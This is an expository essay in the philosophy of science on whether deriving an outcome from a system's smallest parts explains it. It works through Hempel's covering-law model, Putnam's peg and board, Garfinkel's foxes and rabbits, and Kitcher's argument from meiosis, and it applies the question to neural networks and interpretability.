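# Micro-level derivation and macro-level explanation, from pegs and genes to neural networks

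## Derivation, explanation and levels of description

Deriving a fact means showing that it follows from other facts, while explaining it means giving the reason why it holds. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1970s about when one is possible without the other, and in particular about whether deriving a fact from a system's smallest parts always explains it.

A floating ice cube gives the question a concrete form. Put one in a glass of water that is full to the brim, and wait. The ice sticks up above the surface, so one might expect the glass to overflow as it melts, and it doesn't. The usual account of this is short. A floating body displaces its own weight of water, and melting does not change the weight, so the meltwater takes up exactly the room that the submerged part of the cube took up before. Now imagine a computer, far larger than any that exists, that starts from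 the position and velocity of every molecule in the glass and calculates where each of them goes over the next hour. At the end of the calculation no water has gone over the rim. Every step from the parts to the outcome is there. Has anyone explained why the glass did not overflow? (The ice cube comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965); the computer does not.)

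The computer's calculation is a micro-derivation, which deduces the outcome from a description of the system's smallest relevant parts and the laws or rules that govern them. The story about weight and displacement is a macro account, which uses coarser terms and leaves open how the molecules realize them. Hilary Putnam and Philip Kitcher argued that a micro-derivation can fail to explain what a macro account explains. Putnam's example was a peg that fits one hole in a board and not another, and Kitcher's was meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Elliott Sober and others reply that a micro-derivation does explain the outcome, only in more detail than some people want. The dispute began over physics, biology and minds, and it now also bears on artificial neural networks, where a computer actually runs the enormous calculation every time somebody uses one.

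### Events and regularities

The standard vocabulary comes from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The explanandum is the fact, event or regularity that needs explaining, and the explanans is the set of statements offered to explain it. Strictly, Hempel and Oppenheim used "explanandum" for the sentence describing the phenomenon, though Hempel later used it for both the sentence and the phenomenon.

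Hempel and Oppenheim point out that to explain an event is to explain why some characteristic occurred at a certain place and time, not everything that happened there. "The glass did not overflow" and "the molecules ended up in exactly these positions" are therefore different explananda, even though both are true of the same glass over the same hour. Only the micro-derivation can explain the exact positions, and both sides can accept that. They disagree about coarse explananda, such as why the glass did not overflow.

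Whether a micro-derivation explains an explanandum may also depend on whether the explanandum is a single event or a regularity. For example, we can ask why one glass did not overflow when its floating ice melted on Tuesday, or why glasses never overflow when floating ice melts in them. The micro-derivation for Tuesday's glass traces the particular paths its molecules followed, and the molecules in other glasses follow different paths. Tracing the paths in a thousand glasses would show that none of them overflowed but, on the face of it, not why the outcome was always the same. So a person can consistently hold that the micro-derivation explains Tuesday's event but not the regularity.

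### Explanation as deduction from laws

Hempel's answer to the question about the glass would have been yes, at least for the single event. On what philosophers call the covering-law model, or in its deductive form the deductive-nomological model (from *nomos*, Greek for law), to explain something is to deduce it from general laws together with particular conditions:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (the conditions)  
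L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (the laws)  
therefore E (the explanandum)

When someone dips a mercury thermometer quickly into hot water, for instance, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises rapidly. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that someone has put it in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand with heat, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The tube warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands and rises. Given these premises, the drop and the rise had to happen, and for Hempel, understanding them means seeing that they had to.

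Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must contain at least one general law that the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. These conditions don't limit how fine-grained the description may be, so a list of every molecule in the glass, together with the laws of motion, satisfies them.

Hempel did consider generality, but as a property of laws. He noticed that any explanation of this form implies a "minimal covering law" that would have been enough by itself, namely that whenever conditions of just this kind hold, an event of just this kind follows. For the ice, it is roughly "whenever ice floats in a glass of water at room temperature and melts, the level stays the same". He saw no reason to insist on such narrow laws, since science aims at broad ones, and Archimedes' principle also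 covers boats on water and marble on mercury. For the imaginary computer, the minimal law is that whenever molecules are arranged and moving in precisely this way, the water stays in. That law will very probably never have a second instance. Hempel would not have disqualified it for that reason, because he argues explicitly against requiring a law to have any particular number of instances.

Hempel and Oppenheim knew from the start that their model had trouble with explanations of regularities. Kepler's laws of planetary motion can be validly deduced from a stronger law, the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law of gases, but nobody would call that deduction an explanation of why the planets move as they do. Deriving Kepler's laws from Newton's does explain it. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say precisely what separates the two cases, so they restricted their formal definition of explanation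 to single events.

They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so that a fully adequate explanation of an event could have been used to predict it. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues against this using the tides. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. Cummins concludes that laws describe what happens, and that in sciences like psychology an explanation has to come from what a system is made of and how it is organized. This is a good argument against treating prediction as enough for explanation. It is weaker against the micro-derivation of the full glass, which starts from the parts and their arrangement, information that a tide table lacks.

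### Hexed salt and surplus detail

*Salmon's Paper* (Kyburg, 1965), a short comment on a talk by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, gives a more awkward case for the covering-law model. Someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt and puts it in water, and the salt dissolves. It is true that every sample of salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water. That this sample dissolved therefore follows validly from true premises, including the premise that it was under a spell, even though the spell had nothing to do with it. *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (Hitchcock, 1995) quotes the case alongside one of Salmon's own, about a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant.

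Hitchcock adds a tidier example. A pool player chalks her cue, some blue chalk comes off on the cue ball, and the cue ball knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The result can be deduced using the true statement that systems containing objects with blue spots conserve their momentum. One might object that this statement is not a law, but Hitchcock answers that the same objection applies to the examples of the spell and the pills. In all three cases, the outcome would have been the same without the factor in question. The salt, for instance, would have dissolved with no spell on it. Hitchcock concludes only that a decent account of explanation should count a factor as relevant roughly when the outcome would have been different without it. That is enough to show that a valid deduction from true generalizations can fail to explain.

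That helps Putnam and Kitcher less than it seems to, because they object to micro-derivations for including overly specific detail, not irrelevant detail. In the pool example, someone might explain the shot by giving the cue ball's momentum to twelve decimal places. The momentum is relevant, since a large enough change to it would have altered the result, but any momentum within some margin would have sunk the eight ball. The twelve decimals are therefore more specific than the outcome needs, whereas the chalk spot is irrelevant because no change to it would have made a difference. The molecules in the full glass are like the decimals, since together they make up the weight of the ice and the volume of the water, on which the level depends.

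Kyburg's argument differs from the list of molecules, even if both contain irrelevant detail. Someone on Putnam's side could say, with some justification, that the exact momentum amounts to "somewhere within the margin" plus "at this value and not another one within the margin", and that the added part is as irrelevant as the spell. But we can delete the spell from Kyburg's argument and keep the rest. We cannot shorten the list of molecules in this way, because no line states the weight of the ice and every line we delete removes a little of what fixes that weight.

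### Bridge principles and multiple realizability

The ice cube example requires hardly any translation between levels, since molecules have weight just as ice does. Temperature is harder to translate. Ernest Nagel remarks in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that someone who says the milk is at 10 °C is surely not saying anything about the energies of molecules, and that a single molecule cannot be said to have a temperature. How, then, could anyone deduce a statement about temperature from premises that don't contain the word?

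Nagel answers with the gas law. Treat a gas in a container of volume V as a crowd of tiny, perfectly elastic balls, and take the pressure p to be the average push that they give the walls. Newton's mechanics, with a statistical assumption about how the molecules are spread over positions and speeds, then yields

pV = 2E/3

where E is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, scaled by how many there are. Experiment had already given pV = kT, where T is the temperature and k is constant for a given quantity of gas. The deduction goes through once one adds the postulate that 2E/3 = kT. A statement of this sort, which links a term of the higher-level theory to terms of the lower-level one, is a bridge principle. Nagel calls the whole procedure reduction: the explanation of one theory or set of laws by another. The textbook version, as *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional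 reduction* sets it out, calls for a bridge principle that runs in both directions for each concept in the reduced laws, so that a thing has the higher-level property F if and only if it has the lower-level property P.

The gas derivation does not track individual molecules. Nagel explains that nobody can ascertain the molecules' positions and velocities at an instant, so the physicist needs the statistical assumption to make progress. This classic example of successful reduction leaves out nearly all the detail that the imaginary computer keeps, and it is therefore not evidence that calculating molecule by molecule explains a gas's behavior.

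The requirement that bridge principles run both ways led to an objection based on multiple realizability, the idea that different lower-level properties, in different systems, can realize the same higher-level property. For example, a spring-loaded bar, a sheet of strong glue, and a bucket with a tipping plank across the top are all mousetraps, but they have very little in common besides what they do to mice. Putnam used the idea to argue that pain is not identical with any one kind of brain state, since animals that are built very differently seem to feel it. Jerry Fodor used it to argue against reduction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, he argued that the lower-level side of a bridge principle would have to be a long list of alternatives (spring or glue or bucket or…), and that no law of physics is likely to include such a list.

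Reductionists have replied in two ways. Robert Richardson pointed out that Nagel's deductions need only a one-way link, from the lower-level property to the higher. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim proposed to reduce case by case, as physicists do with temperature, which is one property in a gas, another in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, and another in a plasma. These replies seem good enough to save derivation, since each mousetrap and each sort of matter still has its own derivation. They help less with regularities that hold across different cases. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, imagines an American who sees a car crash, reaches for a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1. A physiological account can link one way of learning the emergency number, and one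 way of noticing the crash, to one sequence of muscle movements. But another witness learned the number differently and has a different brain, and Pylyshyn objects that such accounts leave out the generalization that covers them both.

Coarse accounts also leave things out. Cummins describes two machines that multiply, one by the method of partial products that children learn at school and the other by repeated addition. The fact that both multiply explains why each gives 288 for 24 times 12. But one has to know their procedures to explain why the repeated adder takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the other machine's time goes up in steps with the number of digits.

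### Three claims of different strength

People who prefer the macro account often speak loosely enough to cover three quite different claims.

The boldest view is that the micro-derivation is not an explanation at all. On this view, the list of molecular paths explains the full glass no better than the spell explains why the salt dissolves. The list violates none of Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions on explanation, so anyone who holds this view needs to supply another condition that it does violate.

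One can instead hold that the micro-derivation explains the outcome, but less well than the macro account does. This requires a scale that ranks accounts lower for including details that could have been different without changing the outcome. The ranking must not depend on who is reading. Otherwise the claim becomes the mildest of the three, that the micro-derivation is merely inconvenient for people because it is too long to read or keep in mind, though a reader with unlimited memory and patience would find nothing missing. Sober's reply to Putnam and Kitcher concedes roughly this mildest claim.

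Imagining that reader helps to tell the claims apart. Suppose we give her the whole calculation for the glass and then tell her about weight and displacement. If the second step teaches her something about why the water stayed in, then the calculation's inconvenience was not its only problem. The test is imperfect, because a reader with such powers could presumably work out the point about weight herself, and it would then be unclear whether the calculation or her further thinking explained the outcome to her.

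Hempel and Oppenheim argue that familiarity cannot be the standard for an explanation, because what feels familiar varies from person to person and from one period to another. This counts against a macro account whose only merit is that it is easy to follow. It counts equally against a feeling they report, that only a theory of the micro-structure gives real understanding because it shows the inner mechanism. The verdict on a micro-derivation can also differ between explananda. Someone might think it a merely inconvenient explanation for Tuesday's glass but no explanation at all of why such glasses never overflow.

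### Neural networks

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum to get a number called its activation. For example, if the incoming numbers are 0.5 and 2 and the weights are 3 and −1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. One common rule turns negative sums into zero, so the activation would be 0. In an ordinary trained network, the weights stay fixed while the activations depend on the input.

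Training sets a network's weights, typically starting from random ones. The program produces an output for an example, a formula measures how far the output is from the desired one, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process repeats many times. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the output is a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next, and most of the training consists of predicting the next piece across an enormous body of text. Engineers choose the network's layout and the training procedure, but nobody writes the weights by hand, and the result is billions of numbers, or more, without labels.

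The forward pass, the step-by-step calculation of an output from the input and the weights, is a micro-derivation of that output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seek a coarser, mechanistic account, which explains which patterns of activations stand for something (such as a language or the subject of a sentence), what the network computes from them, and how these computations combine to produce the behaviour. A behavioural account uses inputs and outputs, training, the model's written reasoning, or the beliefs and goals it appears to have, without referring to internal parts. Both are macro accounts compared with the weights.

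The full calculation for a gas was always hypothetical, because nobody could measure where the molecules were. But anyone with a neural network's weights and enough computing power can run the full calculation and inspect every number in it. Researchers routinely do this and still ask why the model gave its answer. This could mean that the calculation lacks something an explanation needs, or only that no person can take in a billion numbers.

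## Putnam's peg and board

Putnam argued that a complete calculation from the parts could lack something an explanation needs. His example was a wooden board with two holes, a square 1 inch on each side and a circle 1 inch across. He asked why a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one.

Putnam used the example twice. In *Reductionism and the Nature of Psychology* (1973), he used it against reductionism, the doctrine that the laws of psychology, sociology and other higher-level sciences reduce to those of biology, chemistry and ultimately particle physics. He had argued for that doctrine in a 1958 paper with Paul Oppenheim, who was also Hempel's co-author. In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), he took up a more personal worry, that quantum chemistry or something like it might one day prove to be the real explanation of what people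 do. He argued that this can't happen, and used the peg as a simple example of why.

The peg's side is 0.9375 inches, so it fits through the square hole with a sixteenth of an inch to spare. The diagonal of its face is 0.9375 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too long for a rigid peg to fit through a round hole one inch across. Tilting the peg before pushing it straight in doesn't help, because the outline a cube presents to the board has the smallest area when one face lies flat. That area is about 0.88 square inches, and the round hole's is only 0.79.

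The same reasoning applies to many other pegs. *Peg and hole puzzle*, in the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, includes a proof that the largest square inside a circle of diameter a has sides of length √(a²/2). For a one-inch circle, that is about 0.71 inches, so any rigid cube with a side between 0.71 inches and one inch will fit the square hole but not the round one.

### From deduction to explanation

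Brittan (1970), in *Explanation and Reduction*, described it as by then the standard account that to explain a phenomenon is to derive a sentence describing it from other sentences. Putnam's argument against that account runs roughly as follows:

1. From a description of the peg and board as a system of elementary particles, together with the laws of physics, someone could in principle deduce that the peg passes through the square hole and not the round one.
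2. An explanation has to bring out the features of the situation that matter, which here are the sizes, the shapes and the rigidity. The particle description buries them in a mass of other information.
3. The geometrical account brings them out, and it would be correct for a rigid peg of any material.
4. So the fact that someone can deduce the peg's behaviour from the particles does not mean that the particles explain it.

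The opening premise is a large concession to the reductionist. The claim that the peg will not go through the round hole covers every attempt to push it through, but a calculation that follows the particles through one push shows only that this push failed. To deduce the general claim, the computer would have to cover every possible angle and force. The micro-derivation is therefore harder if the explanandum is the fact that no push succeeds than if it is one failed push. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) discusses the peg as a single occurrence, which is the version most favourable to the micro-derivation.

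The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The particles together make up the peg's size and shape, so they are not irrelevant in the way that a dissolving spell is irrelevant to salt. Putnam's complaint must be that the description leaves out sides and diagonals, so a reader would have to work these out and then notice that nothing else mattered. Most of his critics ask whether that is a defect in the explanation or a burden on the reader.

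Putnam also concluded that explanation is not transitive. Deduction is transitive, meaning that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. The arrangement of the particles entails the peg's rigidity and shape, which entail that it stops at the round hole, so the arrangement entails that it stops there. On Putnam's view, each step can be a good explanation even though the arrangement of the particles does not explain why the peg stops. If he is right, then even if physics explains chemistry, chemistry explains biology, and biology explains psychology, it does not follow that physics explains psychology.

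### What the particles do explain

The geometric explanation works only if the peg is rigid, and the geometry doesn't explain why it is. A peg of soft putty with the same dimensions would go through the round hole if someone pushed hard enough. Haug's *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* says that stiffness depends on the material's components, the kind of bonds between them, the angles between those bonds, and the material's entropy, among other things. Entropy matters especially in rubber, which pulls back when stretched because its long molecules can coil up in far more ways than they can lie straight.

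Putnam asked why the peg passes through one hole and not the other. The shapes of the holes make the difference. The peg is equally rigid at both holes, so neither its rigidity nor the bonds behind it can explain why it passes through only one. The answer takes that rigidity for granted, and the microstructure explains it. The microstructure becomes central if the question is instead why the wooden peg stops at the round hole when a putty peg of the same size goes through. The shapes are then the same and the materials differ, so the answer has to explain how the bonds make wood behave differently from putty.

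This doesn't settle whether explanation is transitive, because in many ordinary cases it seems to be. If a spark explains a fire and the fire explains the loss of a barn, the spark seems to explain the loss too. The peg's behavior can be explained by a similar chain. The bonds in the wood are too strong to bend or break by hand, so the corners stay the same distance apart, so the diagonal stays at 1.33 inches and the peg doesn't fit through the round hole. This account mentions the parts and still seems explanatory. It is very short because it leaves out where each particle is and keeps only the fact that the bonds are strong enough. (Michael Strevens later proposed a procedure for cutting explanations down in this way.) The peg is therefore much better evidence against explaining with a complete list of particles than against explanations that mention particles at all.

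### Lugg's reply

Andrew Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* (1974) answered the first version of the argument a year after it appeared. Lugg pointed out that a reductionist can keep the principle that deducibility guarantees explanation and deny that an explanation has to be revealing. The particle calculation would then be a good explanation that reveals little, and only revealing explanation would fail to be transitive. Lugg noticed that Putnam himself sometimes wrote of "revealing" explanations, which is an odd phrase if every explanation is revealing.

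Kyburg's hexed salt shows that the guarantee is too strong as a general principle. Someone who takes Lugg's option therefore needs to add that the premises must be relevant to the outcome. The particle calculation still counts as an explanation under the amended principle, because the particles jointly determine the size, shape and rigidity on which the outcome depends. Lugg's option therefore remains defensible for a single push, and Putnam needs a further reason to think that unrevealing explanations are not explanations.

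The option looks weaker for the general fact, for the same reason as with the thousand glasses of melting ice. Separate deductions for every arrangement of particles that makes up a cube of this size would show that none of them goes through the round hole, but it isn't obvious that they would show why the result is always the same.

Lugg thought a stronger objection was that Putnam's conclusion about reductionism follows only if a reduction has to explain, whereas Lugg held that it only has to derive. Nagel could not have made this objection, because he defined reduction as the explanation of one theory by another. The objection protects reductionism only by making it a thesis about what can be derived from what, and it does not refute Putnam's claim that a fact can be derived without being explained.

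In a separate argument, Putnam denied that the derivations exist, which would make the complaint beside the point. He said that nobody can deduce from the structure of brains and nervous systems that an economy is capitalist. The deduction would need extra premises about how people and property are arranged, and those are accidents from the standpoint of physics. Lugg replies, convincingly, that if extra premises ruled out reduction, they would also rule it out in the cases that everyone accepts. Kepler's laws don't follow from Newton's, even approximately, without the premises that the sun is far heavier than the planets and that the bodies are far apart, which are also accidents from the standpoint of Newton's theory. The pressure of a gas depends on facts about its container, and even the peg's behaviour doesn't follow from the laws of particle physics without the premise that there is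 a peg.

### A terrible explanation

Sober reports that by the 1975 paper, Putnam no longer cared whether people called the particle story a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. This leaves Putnam undecided between the boldest view of micro-derivations, that they do not explain, and the more moderate view that they explain less well.

Putnam is indifferent to whether a terrible explanation is still an explanation, but the answer matters to his argument. If it is, then the particles do explain why the peg stops, and the peg is no longer a case in which explanation fails to be transitive. The example shows only that two good explanations can combine into a bad one, which is very close to what Lugg had offered.

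Putnam insisted that the ranking was not a matter of taste. He held that a more general explanation is better because science looks for laws and a more general explanation helps to reveal them. The geometrical account applies to wood, steel and glass, whereas a description of every particle in one wooden peg applies only to that peg, and only for a moment. One of Sober's replies is that there are also laws about the particles.

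Generality is also an awkward standard for Putnam's own account. The figure of 15/16 of an inch is more exact than necessary, because anything from 0.71 inches to one inch would have given the same result. An account that gives the range is more general and does seem slightly better. But nobody would deny that the exact figure explains why the peg stops, so some unnecessary precision must be tolerable. An account can also be too general. "The peg stopped because its shape did not suit the hole" covers every possible peg and hole, but the listener learns almost nothing from it. A usable standard would have to include some reason to stop generalizing before that point.

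### Foxes and rabbits

Putnam also quoted with approval Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions", meaning that it should still hold if the facts it starts from change slightly. Garfinkel developed this idea in his book *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with an example about a rabbit.

A fox has eaten the rabbit, and there are two accounts of why. One starts from the particular animals, with their positions, physiology and reaction times, and follows the rabbit into the path of the fox. The other cites the large number of foxes in the area. Behind it stands the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard pair of equations for predators and prey. The equation for the prey is

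dR/dt = aR − bRF

where R is the density of rabbits, F is the density of foxes, a is the rate at which rabbits multiply, and b measures how often a meeting ends badly for the rabbit. The foxes remove rabbits at the rate bRF, so each rabbit runs a risk of bF per unit of time, and if the density of foxes stays constant its chance of escaping them for a time t is e^(−bFt). With invented numbers, let b be 0.1 per month for each fox per square kilometre. Where there is one fox per square kilometre, a rabbit has about a 55% chance of escaping the foxes for six months. Where there are five, it has about a 5% chance.

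Garfinkel held that the account of the individual animals buries the explanation under facts that are irrelevant to why the rabbit was eaten, while the account in terms of fox density stays correct however the foxes are spread around. He also held that the two accounts answer different questions. The detailed account explains why this fox ate the rabbit at this place and time, while the density of foxes explains why the rabbit was eaten at all. If the rabbit had turned left at the hedge, that fox would have missed it, but in a field full of foxes another would very probably have caught it within the next two days. Someone who knew only the detailed account might wrongly conclude that turning left would have saved the rabbit's life.

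Some questions can be answered only by the detailed account. The density of foxes cannot explain why this rabbit died when its littermate survived, since both ran the same risk. It also explains little about a rabbit that dies where foxes are rare. That rabbit was unlucky, and explaining its death mostly means describing how it met the fox.

The fox and rabbit example illustrates Garfinkel's condition better than the peg does. A slight change in the rabbit's path breaks the deduction that this fox catches it. The peg, however, still stops at the round hole if every molecule in it moves slightly, and the physicist could deduce this by applying the same laws to the new positions. Read literally, then, Garfinkel's condition holds for the particle calculation. But a person who has run the calculation once does not know whether the outcome depended delicately on the starting positions, and she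 would have to run it again from many others to find out. The geometrical account shows immediately that the result changes when the peg's side drops to 0.71 inches or reaches one inch.

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, later applied a related test to the generalizations in an explanation instead of its starting assumptions. On his account, a generalization can explain if it would continue to hold under a relevant range of changes, and it can be more or less stable. This test doesn't obviously favour the geometrical account either. The rule that cubes of this size stop at round holes of that size fails if the cube is putty or someone uses a sledgehammer, while the laws that govern the particles hold in both cases. An appeal to stability therefore has to specify which changes count. In Putnam's case, they have to be changes in the peg's material and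 the arrangement of its particles that preserve its size, shape and rigidity.

### A peg with only one possible material

All of this suggests that the geometrical account is better because it covers many materials, that is, because of multiple realizability. But in a footnote that Sober quotes from the 1975 paper, Putnam says it would be wrong to identify psychological states with their physical realizations even if physics allowed only the usual protoplasm and DNA to realize human psychology. His reason is that the identification would have no explanatory value in psychology.

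Sober calls the remark curious. If a higher-level property has only one possible realization, the two properties belong to exactly the same things, and an explanation that cites the higher-level property is no more general than one that cites its realization. Sober finds it unclear what other advantage the higher-level explanation would have, so he sets the footnote aside. One could partly reconcile the footnote with the rest of the paper by counting cases that are conceivable but physically impossible. Putnam's own list of what the peg might consist of, which Haug quotes, includes a continuous rigid substance with no molecules.

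Haug reads Putnam's discussion of the peg as relying on multiple realizability, but argues that it didn't need to. On his view, a higher-level explanation can be better because it leaves out irrelevant detail, even if the properties it cites have only one possible realization. He compares having some hue with having some colour. Everything that has a hue has a colour, and vice versa, so neither property is more general. But hue is more abstract in the sense that it varies in only one way, while colour varies in hue, saturation and brightness. The same holds for two descriptions of a ball that moves in a straight line without spinning. One gives only its motion along the line, and the other adds an equation for its rotation and sets the rotation to zero. Both apply to the same balls, but the one without the extra equation better explains where the ball ends up.

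Haug says the same is true of the peg. Squareness varies only in side length, circularity only in diameter, and rigidity only in the force needed to produce a given amount of bending. The underlying physical properties also vary in the kind of component, the bonds, the angles and the entropy, none of which is needed to explain why the peg stops. A reductionist might try to match the generality of the geometrical account by taking every possible arrangement of particles that makes a 15/16-inch peg and joining them with "or" into a single property. Haug grants that this property would apply to exactly the right pegs, but it would still include all the extra ways of varying, and so more detail than the explanation needs.

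Haug anticipates the objection that no one could know the bonds and angles are irrelevant without changing them and seeing that the peg still stops. He answers that people can discover and confirm the rule about pegs and holes while knowing nothing of its microscopic basis. That is true, but it doesn't show that the bonds and angles are irrelevant. People also discovered and confirmed the pattern of the tides while knowing nothing about gravity, which causes the tides. Showing that a factor is irrelevant, and not just unknown, requires some idea of what would happen if it were different. For pegs this is easy to find out, since anyone can cut one from oak, brass or ice and see that it stops at the same hole.

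## Kitcher's case from the genetics of inheritance

Showing that the molecules don't matter is much harder for genes than for a peg, because nobody can rebuild a living cell from other materials to see whether it passes on its genes in the same way. Philip Kitcher nevertheless argued that they don't matter, at least for explaining one of the best-known facts about inheritance. In *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, Kitcher (1984) asked what the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 had done for classical genetics, the science that Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students developed from breeding experiments with fruit flies. He thought molecular biology had done a great deal for it, but he rejected the popular view among philosophers that molecular biology was reducing classical genetics in Nagel's sense, by explaining its laws.

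Classical geneticists made a lot of progress without knowing what genes consist of. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, Morgan said that it made no difference to genetic experiments whether a gene was a material particle or a hypothetical unit.

### Mendel's second law and meiosis

A gene is roughly a stretch of DNA that affects some trait, and its different versions are called alleles. Genes sit on chromosomes, which in most animals and many plants come in matching pairs, with one member of each pair from each parent. These organisms have two copies of most genes, and the two copies may be different alleles. Their gametes (eggs and sperm, or egg cells and pollen in plants) get only one chromosome from each pair, and so one copy of each gene.

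Gregor Mendel's second law is about two genes at once. Suppose a pea plant has alleles A and a of a gene for seed shape, and alleles B and b of a gene for seed colour. Its gametes can carry AB, Ab, aB or ab, and according to the law each combination has a probability of 1/4. Knowing that a pollen grain carries A therefore doesn't help a breeder predict whether it carries B or b.

Meiosis, the cell division that produces gametes, explains why. The cell first copies its chromosomes. The two members of each pair then line up side by side near the middle of the spindle, a system of threads that stretches between two poles, with each member facing a different pole. The members of each pair move apart, and a second division separates the copies, leaving four cells, each with one chromosome from each pair. If the two genes are on different pairs, the pairs can line up in two ways. The cell produces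 AB and ab gametes when A and B face the same pole, and Ab and aB gametes when A and b do. If both alignments are equally common, a large number of dividing cells will produce all four combinations in equal numbers.

The law fails for genes that lie close together on one chromosome. Suppose that a plant has A and B on one member of a pair and a and b on the other, which geneticists write as AB/ab. If chromosomes always stayed whole, its gametes would all be AB or ab. But before the members of a pair separate, they can exchange matching segments, a process called recombination. Let r be the proportion of gametes that end up with one of the new combinations. The frequencies are then

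AB and ab: (1 − r)/2 each  
Ab and aB: r/2 each

With r = 0.1, AB and ab each make up 45% of the gametes, and Ab and aB each make up 5%. With r = 0.5, each of the four types makes up 25%, as the law predicts. The rate is generally lower for genes that are closer together, because an exchange is less likely to occur between them.

### What a reduction would need

Kitcher argued that to reduce classical genetics to molecular biology, in the way that physicists reduced the gas laws to mechanics, one would have to accept three theses:

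- **R1.** Classical genetics contains general laws about how parents transmit genes, and these laws can be the conclusions of derivations.
- **R2.** Bridge principles can link the special vocabulary of classical genetics, such as "gene" and "dominant", to the vocabulary of molecular biology.
- **R3.** Deriving the laws from molecular biology would explain why they hold, to the extent that they do.

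He rejected all of them. Against R1, he pointed out that the textbooks and major papers of classical genetics are full of information about particular genes in fruit flies, maize and bread mould, but contain hardly any laws. The obvious candidate is Mendel's second law, which could be restricted to genes on different chromosome pairs, although even then certain chromosomes occasionally travel together. Kitcher objected that geneticists have no use for the law, not that it is only approximate, since many sciences use approximate laws. Once geneticists know how chromosomes behave, they can calculate the gametes directly, as with AB/ab above, and the same method works for organisms with one set of chromosomes or four. He therefore described classical genetics as a family of reasoning patterns. A geneticist makes a hypothesis about which alleles related individuals carry, where those alleles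 are and what they do, calculates the offspring to expect, and compares them with the actual offspring.

A reductionist could accept most of this and try to derive the results of the method instead of a law. She would still need a molecular definition of a gene, and Kitcher argued against R2 that there is none. Length can't define a gene, because genes vary in length and there are non-genes of every length. A gene also can't be defined as whatever lies between the signals to start and stop copying DNA into RNA, because cells never copy some genes. One such gene in the bacterium *E. coli* is a site where a protein can attach and block the copying of nearby genes. A reductionist could instead list the exact structure of every gene that has ever existed or will exist. Fodor thought no law could include such a long list of alternatives, and Kitcher added that the list would leave out genes that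 might have existed but never will, to which a law should also apply.

The derivation could also use a looser description that fits every gene, such as "consists of DNA or RNA". Kitcher objected that the reductionist would then need a law about how all DNA and RNA is distributed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the cell passes on whole chromosomes, so Mendel's second law holds for any two stretches of DNA on different chromosome pairs, whether or not they are genes. Kitcher himself argued similarly about gene replication, noting that nobody has to decide which segments are genes, since any DNA can replicate. So a reductionist would need a molecular description of a chromosome pair, but not a molecular definition of a gene.

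### Pair separation

To argue against R3, Kitcher first supposed that the law and the bridge principles exist, then asked whether deriving the law from molecular biology would explain it. He thought that the chromosomal account already explains why genes on different chromosome pairs are inherited independently, and that a molecular derivation would only add "a welter of irrelevant detail".

One can also ask why different chromosome pairs separate independently and how the spindle forms. The pairs separate independently because nothing steers the chromosomes from the mother towards one pole and those from the father towards the other. Explaining how the spindle forms may well need some chemistry. Kitcher held that each answer is good for its own question, but that adding the chemistry to the answer about genes makes that answer worse. Like Putnam, he denied that a chain of good explanations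 is always a good explanation itself.

A reductionist will say that the derivation seems not to explain the law only because people cannot follow the molecular detail, and that a being with a better mind would see from it why the law holds. Kitcher answered that the derivation lacks something that no reader's intelligence can supply. He called meiosis a PS-process, for pair separation, in which things come in pairs, a force separates the members of each pair, and one member of each pair goes to each descendant. Splitting a red and a blue pair of gloves between two drawers, with a coin toss for each pair, is also a PS-process. The top drawer has a 1/4 chance of getting both left gloves, for the same reason that a gamete has a 1/4 chance of getting both A and B.

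On this view, the second law holds because meiosis is a pair-separation process, and any such process would distribute things in the way the law describes. Explaining the law therefore requires identifying meiosis as a pair-separation process. But these processes have no common molecular description, since all sorts of bonds could hold the pairs together, and electromagnetic forces, nuclear forces or gravity could pull them apart. A molecular derivation would describe one way of separating pairs in detail without identifying what it shares with the others. The ideal reader might notice the shared feature herself, but she would then have added Kitcher's category to the derivation, and her understanding of why the law holds would come from that category.

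In a footnote, Kitcher rejected a seemingly easier argument, that pair separation can't be a molecular kind because pairs could still separate in a world where matter is continuous and has no molecules, although Putnam had used a similar possibility for the peg. Every actual pair separation involves molecules, and a reductionist can say that she needs only the narrower class of pair separations that molecules carry out. If molecular biology could describe that class as a kind, the derivation would keep everything valuable in the account of the chromosomes. Kitcher's argument therefore depends on the claim that even the pair separations that molecules carry out share no molecular description.

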